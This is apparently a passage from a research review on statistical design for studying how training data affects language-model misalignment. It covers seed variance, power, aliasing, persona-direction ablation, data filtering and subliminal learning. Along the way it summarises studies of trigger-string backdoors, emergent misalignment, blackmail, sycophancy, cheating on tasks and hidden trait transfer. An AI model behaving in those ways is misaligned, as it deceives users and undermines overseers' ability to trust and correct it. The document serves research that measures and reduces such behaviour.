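A tendency to blackmail people is a property of the whole model, so randomising documents within one run can't measure how they affect it. Even if a team precisely measures the model's memory of 10,000 randomised stories, the model has only one blackmail rate, and the run contains nothing to compare it with.

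Some behaviour can be divided into parts that training can affect separately. In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the model to repeat its prompt whenever a particular string of symbols appeared. The model's responses when the string is absent serve as a control, since the treatment was meant to affect only responses when it is present. Similarly, a team could invent several hundred AI characters, randomly assign each to behave well or badly in the training stories, and then ask the model to play each one. This would show whether the model learns how a named character behaves, but not how the stories affect the model when it isn't playing any of the characters, which is what matters for the question about rogue AI.

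Putting several experiments into one run does not solve this problem either. Suppose a team adds insecure code, bad medical advice and stories about rogue AI to the same run, and the finished model misbehaves more often than one trained without them. The three treatments are aliased, because one model was trained on all of them and the other on none. To attribute the increase to one treatment, the team would have to assume that the other two had no effect on misbehaviour.

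That assumption was reasonable for the maths problems, and Bordt and Pawelczyk had tested it. They advise caution when two experiments in the same run target similar behaviour. For misbehaviour, even experiments on unrelated subjects may affect each other, because emergent misalignment spreads across subjects. Finding out which kind of text causes a general disposition therefore requires separate runs, some with the text and some without it.

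## Telling a data effect from run-to-run variation

Separately trained models differ partly by chance, and these differences are easy to mistake for effects of the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek, but no version was more accurate than the original. They spent several weeks treating this as a fault in their data and built five more training datasets. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

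### Sources of variation

Suppose a team trains one model on harmful answers and another on sound ones, and finds misalignment rates of 20% and 14%. Several things besides the data could have changed these rates. Model outputs are partly random, so new answers would give slightly different rates. The team could have asked other questions or worded the same ones differently. Another judge might have scored the answers differently. A second training run on the same data would also have produced a different model.

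The choice of questions can greatly affect the measured misalignment rate. Betley and colleagues reported a 20% rate for GPT-4o on eight questions, which they had picked after the fact because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

The measured misalignment rate also depends on the judge model and the cutoff. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and cutoffs, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own score 94% of the time, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with GPT-4.1-mini's.

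More answers and more questions reduce some of this uncertainty. If a team trains $n$ models on the same data and gives each of them the same $q$ questions $m$ times, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{nqm}$$

The three variances in the numerators describe differences between training runs, between questions, and between answers to the same question. The question term mostly cancels when treatment and control models answer the same questions. But the run term shrinks only as $n$ grows, so collecting more answers from one model doesn't reduce it.

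An error bar calculated from answers, questions or prompt formats therefore describes one trained model. It can show that two models behave differently, but not that the data made them differ. This limitation applies to the error bars that Tice and colleagues calculated over eight prompt formats, and to the intervals that Domingues and colleagues published. Domingues and colleagues say that their intervals don't cover the full variability across fine-tuning runs. Both teams did only one run per condition because more would have cost too much, as is common in pretraining studies.

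Researchers who account only for sampling error can often mistake run-to-run variation for a data effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that a 1,000-question test like theirs has a sampling error of ±3.4 points. If a researcher treats that as the 95% margin for each score, two models count as different when their scores are more than 4.8 points apart. But the standard deviation between Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs was 4.4 points. With that much variation, two models trained on identical data would be more than 4.8 points apart about 44% of the time, not the intended 5%.

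### How many runs a comparison needs

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores that repeated runs of one recipe get on the same test. With $n$ independent runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between the treatment and control averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If $s$ is 5 points and the team has two runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between conditions is also 5 points. An observed difference of 6 points is 1.2 standard errors. Even if the team knows $s$ exactly, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −4 to 16 points.

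To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ with the usual 5% test, the team needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per condition, where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the power. For a difference of 6 points and an $s$ of 5, that is about 11 runs per condition, or 22 in all. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

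| True difference | Runs per condition if $s$ = 3 | If $s$ = 5 | If $s$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 16 | 44 | 175 |
| 6 points | 4 | 11 | 44 |
| 10 points | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The smallest entries are slightly too low because the team also has to estimate $s$ from its runs.

With two runs per condition instead of 11, power falls to 22%. An estimate must also exceed 9.8 points to reach significance, so any significant estimate overstates a true 6-point effect by more than 60%.

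Noise can also hide a real effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning and another on the same number of random examples. The models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, and they concluded that data selection does nothing. But with one run each and an $s$ of 4.4, the standard error of the difference is 6.2 points, so selection could still raise or lower the score by several points.

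$s$ is also hard to estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that three runs are compatible with a true value anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per condition. Across that interval, the number needed ranges from three to about 400. A team with several conditions can estimate $s$ more precisely by pooling the variation within all of them, as Sengupta did with repeated factorial runs.

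### How much repeated runs differ

The best public evidence on run-to-run variation in pretraining comes from groups that repeated the same run many times. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but individual answers were less consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models that differed only in seed scored about 0.5. Two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right, and a behaviour measured on a few test items may be less stable than an average over many.

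Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in training error and drops in performance. If one run in five fails this way, an experiment with one treatment run and one control run has about a one-in-three chance of producing exactly one outlier. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, and the smaller sizes had no outliers. But the Greek models may show the same pattern, since two scored about 76% and one scored 69%. When runs occasionally fail, a standard deviation is a poor summary and the power calculation is only approximate, so it is better to publish the result of every run.

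Larger models do not necessarily vary less from run to run. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

The noise also depends on the behaviour. Reasoning length was fairly stable across the three Greek models, with medians of 132 to 152 words per question, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. The noise depends on the model too. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of training on preferences between answers, the variance between five seeds was 27 to 2,259 times higher, depending on the test, in Mistral-7B than in LLaMA-2-7B at the same setting. A value of $s$ estimated on a different model could therefore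 be badly wrong.

Some data effects are clear despite the noise. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by pretraining a 400-million-parameter model five times on each corpus. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. The difference is about five standard errors, which is convincing at this model size. The larger runs were too expensive to repeat.

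### Sharing seeds between treatment and control

Experimenters often train models in pairs, giving a treatment run and a control run the same seed so that some of their luck cancels. If the outcomes within a pair have a correlation of $r$, and both conditions are equally variable, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_T - \bar y_C) = \frac{2s^2}{n}(1 - r)$$

where $\bar y_T$ and $\bar y_C$ are the treatment and control averages. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, so the 11 runs per condition fall to about six.

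This seems to have worked in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tested whether training a model on artificial strings of symbols before ordinary text improves it. At 3 billion parameters, three seeds without the extra stage gave average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The gains from adding it were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gains varied less than half as much as the scores, which implies an $r$ of about 0.9 if each gain compares two runs with the same seed, though three pairs give only a very rough estimate. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown either a gain or a loss. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested a similar technique in models of 154 million parameters and larger, and found that some identical set-ups produced a gain in one run and a loss in another.

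Sharing seeds doesn't help if $r$ is close to zero, which can easily happen because training magnifies small differences. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Fixing the order removed just 14% of the variance, and fixing the weights removed 23%.

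If weights and order made separate contributions, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of 0.0105, well above the observed 0.0082. Five runs per case are too few to settle this, but either disturbance alone seems enough to change the course of training. Changing the training data also disturbs training, so paired runs may soon share little of their random variation. Even with identical data, Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated a stretch of training from the same checkpoint.

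Sharing seeds can also make a comparison less precise. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with more examples of either a conventional or an unconventional sentence form, using the same five seeds for both. The table shows the change in the model's preference for the conventional form.

| Seed | Conventional form amplified | Unconventional form amplified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.76 | −0.32 | 0.44 |
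| 2 | +0.68 | −0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | +0.84 | −0.35 | 0.49 |
| 4 | +0.71 | −0.28 | 0.43 |
| 5 | +0.66 | −0.26 | 0.40 |

Seeds that produced the largest changes in one direction also tended to produce the largest changes in the other, giving a correlation of −0.95. Some seeds apparently make the model respond more strongly to any training. Sharing seeds between the two treatments therefore made their difference vary more, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.12, compared with about 0.08 for independent seeds. But it made the test of preemption much more precise, because that test used the sum of the two changes, and a negative correlation reduces the variation in a sum. The standard deviation of the sum is only 0.03.

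A paired analysis has another drawback in very small experiments, because it estimates the noise from fewer independent quantities. With two runs per condition, a difference has to exceed 12.7 estimated standard errors to be significant at the 5% level in a paired analysis, compared with 4.3 in an unpaired one. Sharing seeds is still usually sensible, but researchers should calculate the standard error from the observed differences within pairs rather than assume that this has cancelled the random variation.

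### When random choices interact

If the effect of the data depends on the seed, an experiment that uses one seed for both conditions estimates the effect at that seed only. The effect at seed $j$ is $\tau + v_j$, where $\tau$ is the average effect and $v_j$ is the seed's deviation from it. More test questions cannot separate $\tau$ from $v_j$. In the table above, the effect of amplifying the conventional form ranges from 0.66 to 0.84 depending on the seed, which is harmless because the sign never changes. With a smaller average effect, the sign could easily depend on the seed.

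Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) showed in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* that fixing the other random choices at a single setting can be misleading. In one experiment, they gave the language model Flan-T5 a few labelled examples in its prompt and asked it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To measure the effect of example order, they varied the order while keeping all the other random choices fixed at one setting. This gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points, more than the 2.2 points they got by varying everything at once.

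They then repeated the test at many settings of the other choices, such as which examples to use, and averaged the results:

$$\bar s_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{SD}_{k}(y_{mk})$$

Here $y_{mk}$ is the score with order $k$ at setting $m$ of the other choices, and $M$, the number of settings, was 20. The average was 0.9 points, so the single setting had made order look over three times as important as it is on average. A single setting can also understate importance. For another model, Zephyr-7B, the importance of the choice of examples was 0.4 points at a single setting, compared with an average of 0.7.

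These figures are for prompts, but Pecher and colleagues also applied the method to fine-tuning. They found that the importance of data order and initial weights depended on the task, and that both generally mattered less when the model had more categories to choose from. It is therefore safer to run a training-data experiment with several seeds than to repeat one seed under more elaborate control.

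The examples in a dataset are usually a random draw as well. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) redrew random training sets while keeping the training seed fixed, and benchmark scores varied about as much as they did when the training seed changed. If a team trains ten models on the same 6,000 harmful answers, the results show how much the models vary but not how much the results would change with a different 6,000. Drawing a fresh sample of answers for each run would include both kinds of variation.

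### Runs and answers in studies of misalignment

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained far more models than most studies do. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs across repeated attempts or rewordings of a question. They made models misbehave in one of four ways, such as sycophancy or cheating on tasks to get a better score, then measured how much consistency training changed the behaviour. For five of their seven methods, they did about 25 runs for each combination of method and behaviour, using five models with five seeds each.

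The standard deviation was larger than the average change in all 20 of these combinations. The largest average change was a 27.7-point fall in cheating, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. The average can still be informative, because averaging 25 independent runs would reduce the standard error to 5.7 points.

However, the spread combines differences between seeds with differences between models. Cheating fell by 61, 45 and 37 points in three models, so it can hardly have changed on average in the other two. For a claim about models in general, the experiment has closer to five observations than 25, and the standard error is closer to 13 points. The same problem affects the tests in which Africa and Mani count how many runs got better or worse. Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, and they calculate that a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten billion times.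 That calculation treats the runs as independent, although many of them start from the same model.

As they raised their judge's cutoff from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale, the average reduction in emergent misalignment grew from 1.6 to 6.7 points, but at least 96% of the 75 runs they rescored improved at every cutoff. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) collected many answers from few training runs. They selected web documents that strongly activated internal features linked to misalignment, such as texts about villains and domination. They then fine-tuned models on questions and answers that a language model wrote from these documents. The controls used random documents. The table shows the number of misaligned answers.

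| Model and learning rate | Selected documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, low | 5 of 240 | 4 of 480 |
| Gemma 2 9B, high | 15 of 240 | 18 of 480 |
| Gemma 3 27B, low | 5 of 240 | 4 of 480 |
| Gemma 3 27B, high | 25 of 240 | 19 of 480 |

Because the model and learning rate both affect misalignment, the team compared the documents within each row and then combined the rows. This is a stratified test, and its estimate of the common odds ratio is

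$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,o_k}{\sum_k w_k} = 2.32, \qquad o_k = \frac{a_k/b_k}{c_k/d_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{b_k c_k}{N_k}$$

For row $k$, $o_k$ is the odds ratio and $w_k$ is the row's weight in the average. There were $a_k$ misaligned and $b_k$ other answers for the selected documents, $c_k$ misaligned and $d_k$ other answers for the random ones, and $N_k$ answers in total. The selected documents more than doubled the odds of a misaligned answer. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the documents made no difference, was 0.00007.

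Vetter and colleagues warn against taking that figure at face value. Each group of 240 answers came from one model, which answered eight questions 30 times each, and the p-value doesn't account for variation between fine-tuning runs. They add that a single run is underpowered at such low rates, and only the last row is significant by itself. A cruder but more conservative test counts runs instead of answers. If the documents made no difference, four independent pairs of runs would all differ in the same direction one time in eight. Even this slightly overstates the evidence, because all the runs used the same seed. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more seeds, but it is much weaker evidence than the p-value suggests.

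Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, one of those three, the effects were 0.99 and 2.06 on a ten-point scale, and only the larger was significant. Both could easily be noisy measurements of the same effect, so it may be too strong to call the three models inconsistent, as Schreiber and Goldstein do. For the same reason, averaging the effects is more informative than counting how many were significant.

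### Searching many behaviours

The more behaviours a team measures, the more likely it is to find a false effect. If a team ran 28 independent tests at the 5% level and there were no real effects, it would get 1.4 significant results on average and have a 76% chance of at least one. Africa and Mani tested 28 combinations of method and behaviour, and 13 had p-values below 0.05. Six remained significant after they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it to 0.0018. Some of the other seven effects are probably real too, since 13 is far more than 1.4, but the test can't show which.

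The benchmark used by Domingues and colleagues allows many more comparisons. Testing eight behaviours in 104 pairs of models gives 832, so about 42 would pass a 5% test by chance even if the test were correct.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix p-values that ignore variation between runs. All the behaviours are measured on the same two models, so one unlucky run can shift many of them together. If each model gave thousands of answers, the resulting p-values may be so small that they stay significant after almost any correction. Researchers can solve this by choosing the most surprising behaviour, training new treatment and control models with new seeds, and testing only that behaviour, with the questions, judge and cutoff set beforehand.

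## Features that cannot be separated

More training runs reduce chance variation, but they can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together. Suppose a team fine-tunes ten models on medical answers that are all wrong and confidently worded, and ten more on answers that are all sound and cautiously worded. The average misalignment rates are 20% and 2%.

| Dataset | Wrong ($x_1$) | Confident ($x_2$) | Misalignment rate |
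|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Treatment | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The equation from the example of content and format applies here too, with $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the separate effects and $b_{12}$ for the interaction. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now either both 0 or both 1, so their product always has the same value as well. Writing $x$ for that value gives

$$y = b_0 + (b_1 + b_2 + b_{12})\,x$$

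The team can estimate the sum in brackets, which is 18 points, but it can't tell whether the errors account for all 18 points, or the tone does, or the errors add 25 and the tone takes away 7. In general, if two sets of coefficients predict the same result for every available dataset, no number of runs can show which set is right. Statisticians say the separate effects are not identifiable, although their sum is.

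When every document in a collection combines the same two features, picking different documents from that collection doesn't separate them. Aliasing in a fractional factorial design is a milder problem, because the team chose the runs and could add others.

### Features that nearly always coincide

If a few datasets have one feature without the other, the separate effects become identifiable, but the estimates can be very imprecise. Suppose that each feature is present in half of $n$ runs, that $r$ is the correlation between the features across runs, and that $s$ is the standard deviation between repeated runs. Leaving out the interaction, the standard errors are

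$$\mathrm{SE}(b_1) = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n(1-r^2)}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}(b_1+b_2) = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s}{\sqrt{n(1+r)}}$$

The table gives some values for an $s$ of 5 points.

| Runs where the features match | Runs where they differ | $r$ | Error of each separate effect | Error of the joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 38 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
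| 198 | 2 | 0.98 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

With 38 matching runs and two mismatched ones, the 95% interval for each separate effect is about ±7 points. Another 160 matching runs would more than halve the error of the joint effect but leave the separate effects as uncertain as before, because almost all the information about them comes from the two mismatched runs. Replacing eight of the 38 matching runs with mismatched ones would halve the error of the separate effects without adding any runs.

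The documents for those runs may be hard to find and may be unusual in other ways. For example, someone who gives a wrong medical answer hesitantly might be writing about a rarer disease, and the disease would then be a confounder.

### The curator's intent as a common cause

Two features often coincide because the same person or instruction produced both. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain emergent misalignment this way. They draw a causal graph with two paths:

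$$C \to T \to \theta \qquad\qquad C \to S \to \theta$$

$C$ is the curator's intent, or more generally the process that generated the data. It determines both the task $T$ and the persona $S$, the character the answers seem to come from. Fine-tuning encodes both in the weights $\theta$. In the insecure-code dataset, the task is to write vulnerable code and the persona is someone who conceals malicious intent. Every example has both, so nothing in the dataset distinguishes learning the task from learning the persona.

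The graph also suggests why the misbehaviour spreads. A model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ can be written as a mixture over the personas $p$ it might adopt:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

If fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely on all prompts, misaligned answers will appear even on prompts unrelated to code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite the educational-code control as support for this explanation, since it kept the code the same and changed the apparent intent.

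A single misalignment rate can't separate $T$ from $S$, but fine-tuning also changes millions of weights, and the pattern of those changes contains more information. To use it, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that each example's push on the weights is the sum of a persona part and a task part. They then make three assumptions about the parts:

- The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength varies.
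- The task pushes in many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords left in the source.
- The persona's push is much stronger than the task's, because the pretrained model had no reason to expect this persona to accompany this task and so has more to learn.

If all three hold, the strongest single direction in the weight changes should be the persona. In matrix terms, this direction consists of the top singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$, and the true persona direction consists of $u_S$ and $v_S$. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

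$$|u_1^{\top}u_S|\,|v_1^{\top}v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The left side is 1 if the match is perfect and 0 if the directions are unrelated. On the right, $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength of the persona's push, $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ is the strength of the average task push, $r_T$ is the number of directions the task is spread over, $\tau$ measures how much the task push varies between examples, and $N$ is the number of examples.

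With many examples, the last term vanishes. If the persona is then five times as strong as the task and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If they are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing. More data wouldn't help, because $N$ doesn't appear in the middle term.

The team then uses the direction to change the training. They fine-tune a model normally, record the top direction for each weight matrix, discard the model and fine-tune again from the start. In this second run they remove that direction from every gradient $g$:

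$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1v_1^{\top}\rangle\, u_1v_1^{\top}$$

This prevents the model from relying on the direction more than it already did, without deleting what it learned in pretraining.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Direction blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers, coherent ones only | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Vulnerable code on new tasks | 93.9% | 92.3% |
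| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers, coherent ones only | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Bad medical advice | Match to the intended style (0 to 5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Financial substance (0 to 5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The insecure-code result is the best evidence for the method. If the top direction had represented the task, blocking it would have ruined the model's ability to write vulnerable code. That ability hardly changed, though the model with the direction blocked was trained for three passes through the data, against about two for ordinary fine-tuning. It is less certain that the direction represents only a persona. Even with incoherent answers counted, blocking it reduced the misalignment rate from 59.1% in the ordinary model to zero, so the direction may also carry more general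 damage from fine-tuning.

The financial posts came from Reddit and are the only data here written by people. The original model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time, so blocking the direction removed a little over half of the shift. The original model also scored 1.69 for financial substance, higher than either fine-tuned version. Training on these posts made the model worse at the task, so it is hard to say that the method preserved task performance.

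When the assumptions fail, the theorem does not apply. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this desirable, because the method shouldn't identify a persona that doesn't dominate. But the calculation always returns some top direction, and with a narrow task that direction could represent the task. They recommend checking for a large gap between the first and second singular values. In the medical and financial experiments, the first was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, respectively, which shows that one direction dominates but not what it represents. To find that out, researchers have to block the direction and test the model, so they need to know which unwanted behaviour to test for.

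### Shares that must sum to one

Data mixtures link features in another way. The shares of a corpus add up to one, so nobody can raise the share of one kind of text without lowering the share of another. Suppose a behaviour depends on the shares $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ of stories, code and other web text:

$$y = b_0 + b_1w_1 + b_2w_2 + b_3w_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Adding the same number to $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ and subtracting it from $b_0$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the differences between these three coefficients are identifiable. Moving a share $\delta$ from code to stories changes the behaviour by $\delta(b_1 - b_2)$, while moving it from web text changes it by $\delta(b_1 - b_3)$. A claim about the effect of "more stories" is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the stories replaced.

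Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, varied the share of interventional data in training from 0 to 100% to find out how language models learn the direction of cause and effect. Interventional data record what happens after someone sets a variable to a chosen value, while observational data record variables as they naturally occur. Many researchers expect a larger share of interventional data to teach causation better. Xun generated artificial worlds in which a hidden factor makes X and Y move in opposite directions, even though raising X raises Y. Each model had 25.7 million parameters and trained on about 1.28 million samples, each of which was interventional with probability $\alpha$.

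| Interventional share $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Accuracy showed no steady trend as $\alpha$ rose. Xun attributes the 0.5 at the start to blind guessing. The predicted response more than doubled in size, from 0.169 to 0.384, but kept pointing in the wrong direction. Each accuracy seems to be based on about ten test worlds, so the differences between levels are too small to interpret.

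Even with thousands of worlds, a flat trend would have more than one explanation. A model at $\alpha = 0.3$ trained on about 384,000 interventional samples and 896,000 observational ones, and at $\alpha = 0.7$ the numbers were reversed. If both kinds were equally useful, replacing one with the other would leave the trend flat, even though adding more of either might help.

Xun found a better explanation in the four records that accompany each question, which had been observational at every level of $\alpha$. Xun held $\alpha$ at 1 and trained models with different kinds of records. With only observational records, the model got the direction right in 7 of 50 worlds and reversed it in 29. With half observational and half interventional records, it got 18 right and reversed 19. With only interventional records, it got 41 right and reversed 4.

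Half of the records in the mixed condition were interventional, so its errors could have come from having too few interventional records or from having any observational ones. Xun tested these explanations separately by changing the record counts at test time. Giving the mixed model four interventional records instead of two didn't fix the errors (4 of 8 worlds correct), but erasing the observational records did (7 of 9). The samples are small, but they suggest that the observational records caused the errors.

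A team can fix counts in training data too, by keeping all the ordinary text and adding stories to it. This lengthens training, which may have an effect of its own. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of stories and ordinary documents, and $c$ is the effect per document of training for longer, then

$$y = b_0 + b_1n_1 + b_2n_2 + c\,(n_1 + n_2)$$

Adding stories estimates $b_1 + c$, and replacing ordinary documents with stories estimates $b_1 - b_2$. No design estimates $b_1$ alone, because new text must either lengthen training or replace other text. A developer with a fixed computing budget needs the effect of the replacement, while one who has a new collection and can train for longer needs the effect of the addition.

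### Features spread through the data or already in the model

A feature may also not vary between the treatment and the control. If nearly every document contains it, or the model learned it before the experiment began, filtering leaves it in both.

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, came across this when they tried to remove ordinary chatbot habits. They took OLMo 3 7B after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 conversations, a 1% sample of the data its developers had used. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during this stage:

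- using bold and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

The researchers scored every conversation for its likely contribution to each behaviour. They did this by having a language model read the conversations, and by using a probe (a simple classifier) to detect the behaviour in OLMo's activations. They also compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and estimated influence from gradients. For each method, they removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of conversations, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing the same number at random.

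For most behaviours, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. The clearest example is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the conversations (roughly 50) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing the 2,500 highest-scoring conversations did not reduce how often the model produced the phrase.

That doesn't quite prove that the phrase survives without examples. The language-model judge was instructed to ignore a conversation's topic and look for indirect influences, such as deference and hedging, so its top 2,500 may have missed some conversations that contain the phrase itself. Deleting every match from a keyword search would have been a useful extra test.

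Refusal was the exception. Removing the conversations that the judge or the probe selected made the model refuse less often. Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned a model on programming problems only, which did not increase refusal. Adding the top 25% of the selected conversations restored refusal. Finding the effect in both directions is good evidence that these conversations teach the model to refuse.

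Most of the other behaviours appeared even when the model trained only on programming problems, though bold formatting and validating feelings were less pronounced. When the team removed bold formatting from the training text by deleting every pair of asterisks that marks it, the model still used bold in the same share of answers. This result is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

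The model trained on data filtered with the probe made fewer references to ethical frameworks, but only because the training run had failed. The model had barely become an assistant, and it scored like the midtrained model on all the other behaviours too.

Rosser and Lee built a positive control, a case where they knew which data caused the behaviour, to check that their methods could work. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to remove 6,000 documents.

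| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misalignment after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe therefore work when half the data is visibly bad, so a simple fault in the procedure did not cause the earlier failures. This doesn't show that they can find a weak influence spread over thousands of ordinary conversations, which is a much harder task.

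Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The model might learn the behaviours from faint signals in almost every fine-tuning conversation, so that any large enough sample would have the same effect. Or the midtrained model might already contain assistant personas with these habits, which fine-tuning on almost any chat data would bring out.

They favour the latter for OLMo 3, whose midtraining included instructions and worked reasoning. To test this, they compared the models again after either starting each midtrained response with "Okay" or discarding responses that weren't usable answers from an assistant. This narrowed the gap between the midtrained and fine-tuned models for most of the behaviours and closed it for some. Much of what had looked like new habits was the fine-tuned model answering questions more consistently. Substantial gaps remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating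 feelings, and starting with "Okay" did not increase refusal.

They also repeated two of the filtering experiments on a version of OLMo that had been through pretraining but not midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, which fits the idea that midtraining had supplied part of the behaviour. But it still removed less of the behaviour than they expected, so both explanations may be partly right.

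### Features that are invisible in the text

Even a careful reader of the training data can miss the feature that matters. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. The experiments in which a misaligned model passed on its misalignment through lists of numbers are examples. *Subliminal Learning* summarises another of the original experiments, in which a teacher that favours owls writes number sequences and a student trained on them comes to favour owls too.

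The researchers used controls to rule out simpler explanations. In one version that Anthropic describes, a teacher model trained on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on a set of problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. The student trained on these answers still became misaligned, while students of several well-behaved teachers did not. Language models could not reliably find the trait in the data, and people who read many examples did not find it either.

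Another control uses the same text with different student models. The trait passed only to students built on the same base model as the teacher. The signal therefore seems to depend on the weights that the two share, since any capable model could presumably learn a hidden meaning in the numbers.

A short calculation shows why shared weights could matter. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and further training has moved the teacher by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One small training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and

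$$\delta \cdot \eta J^{\top}J\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

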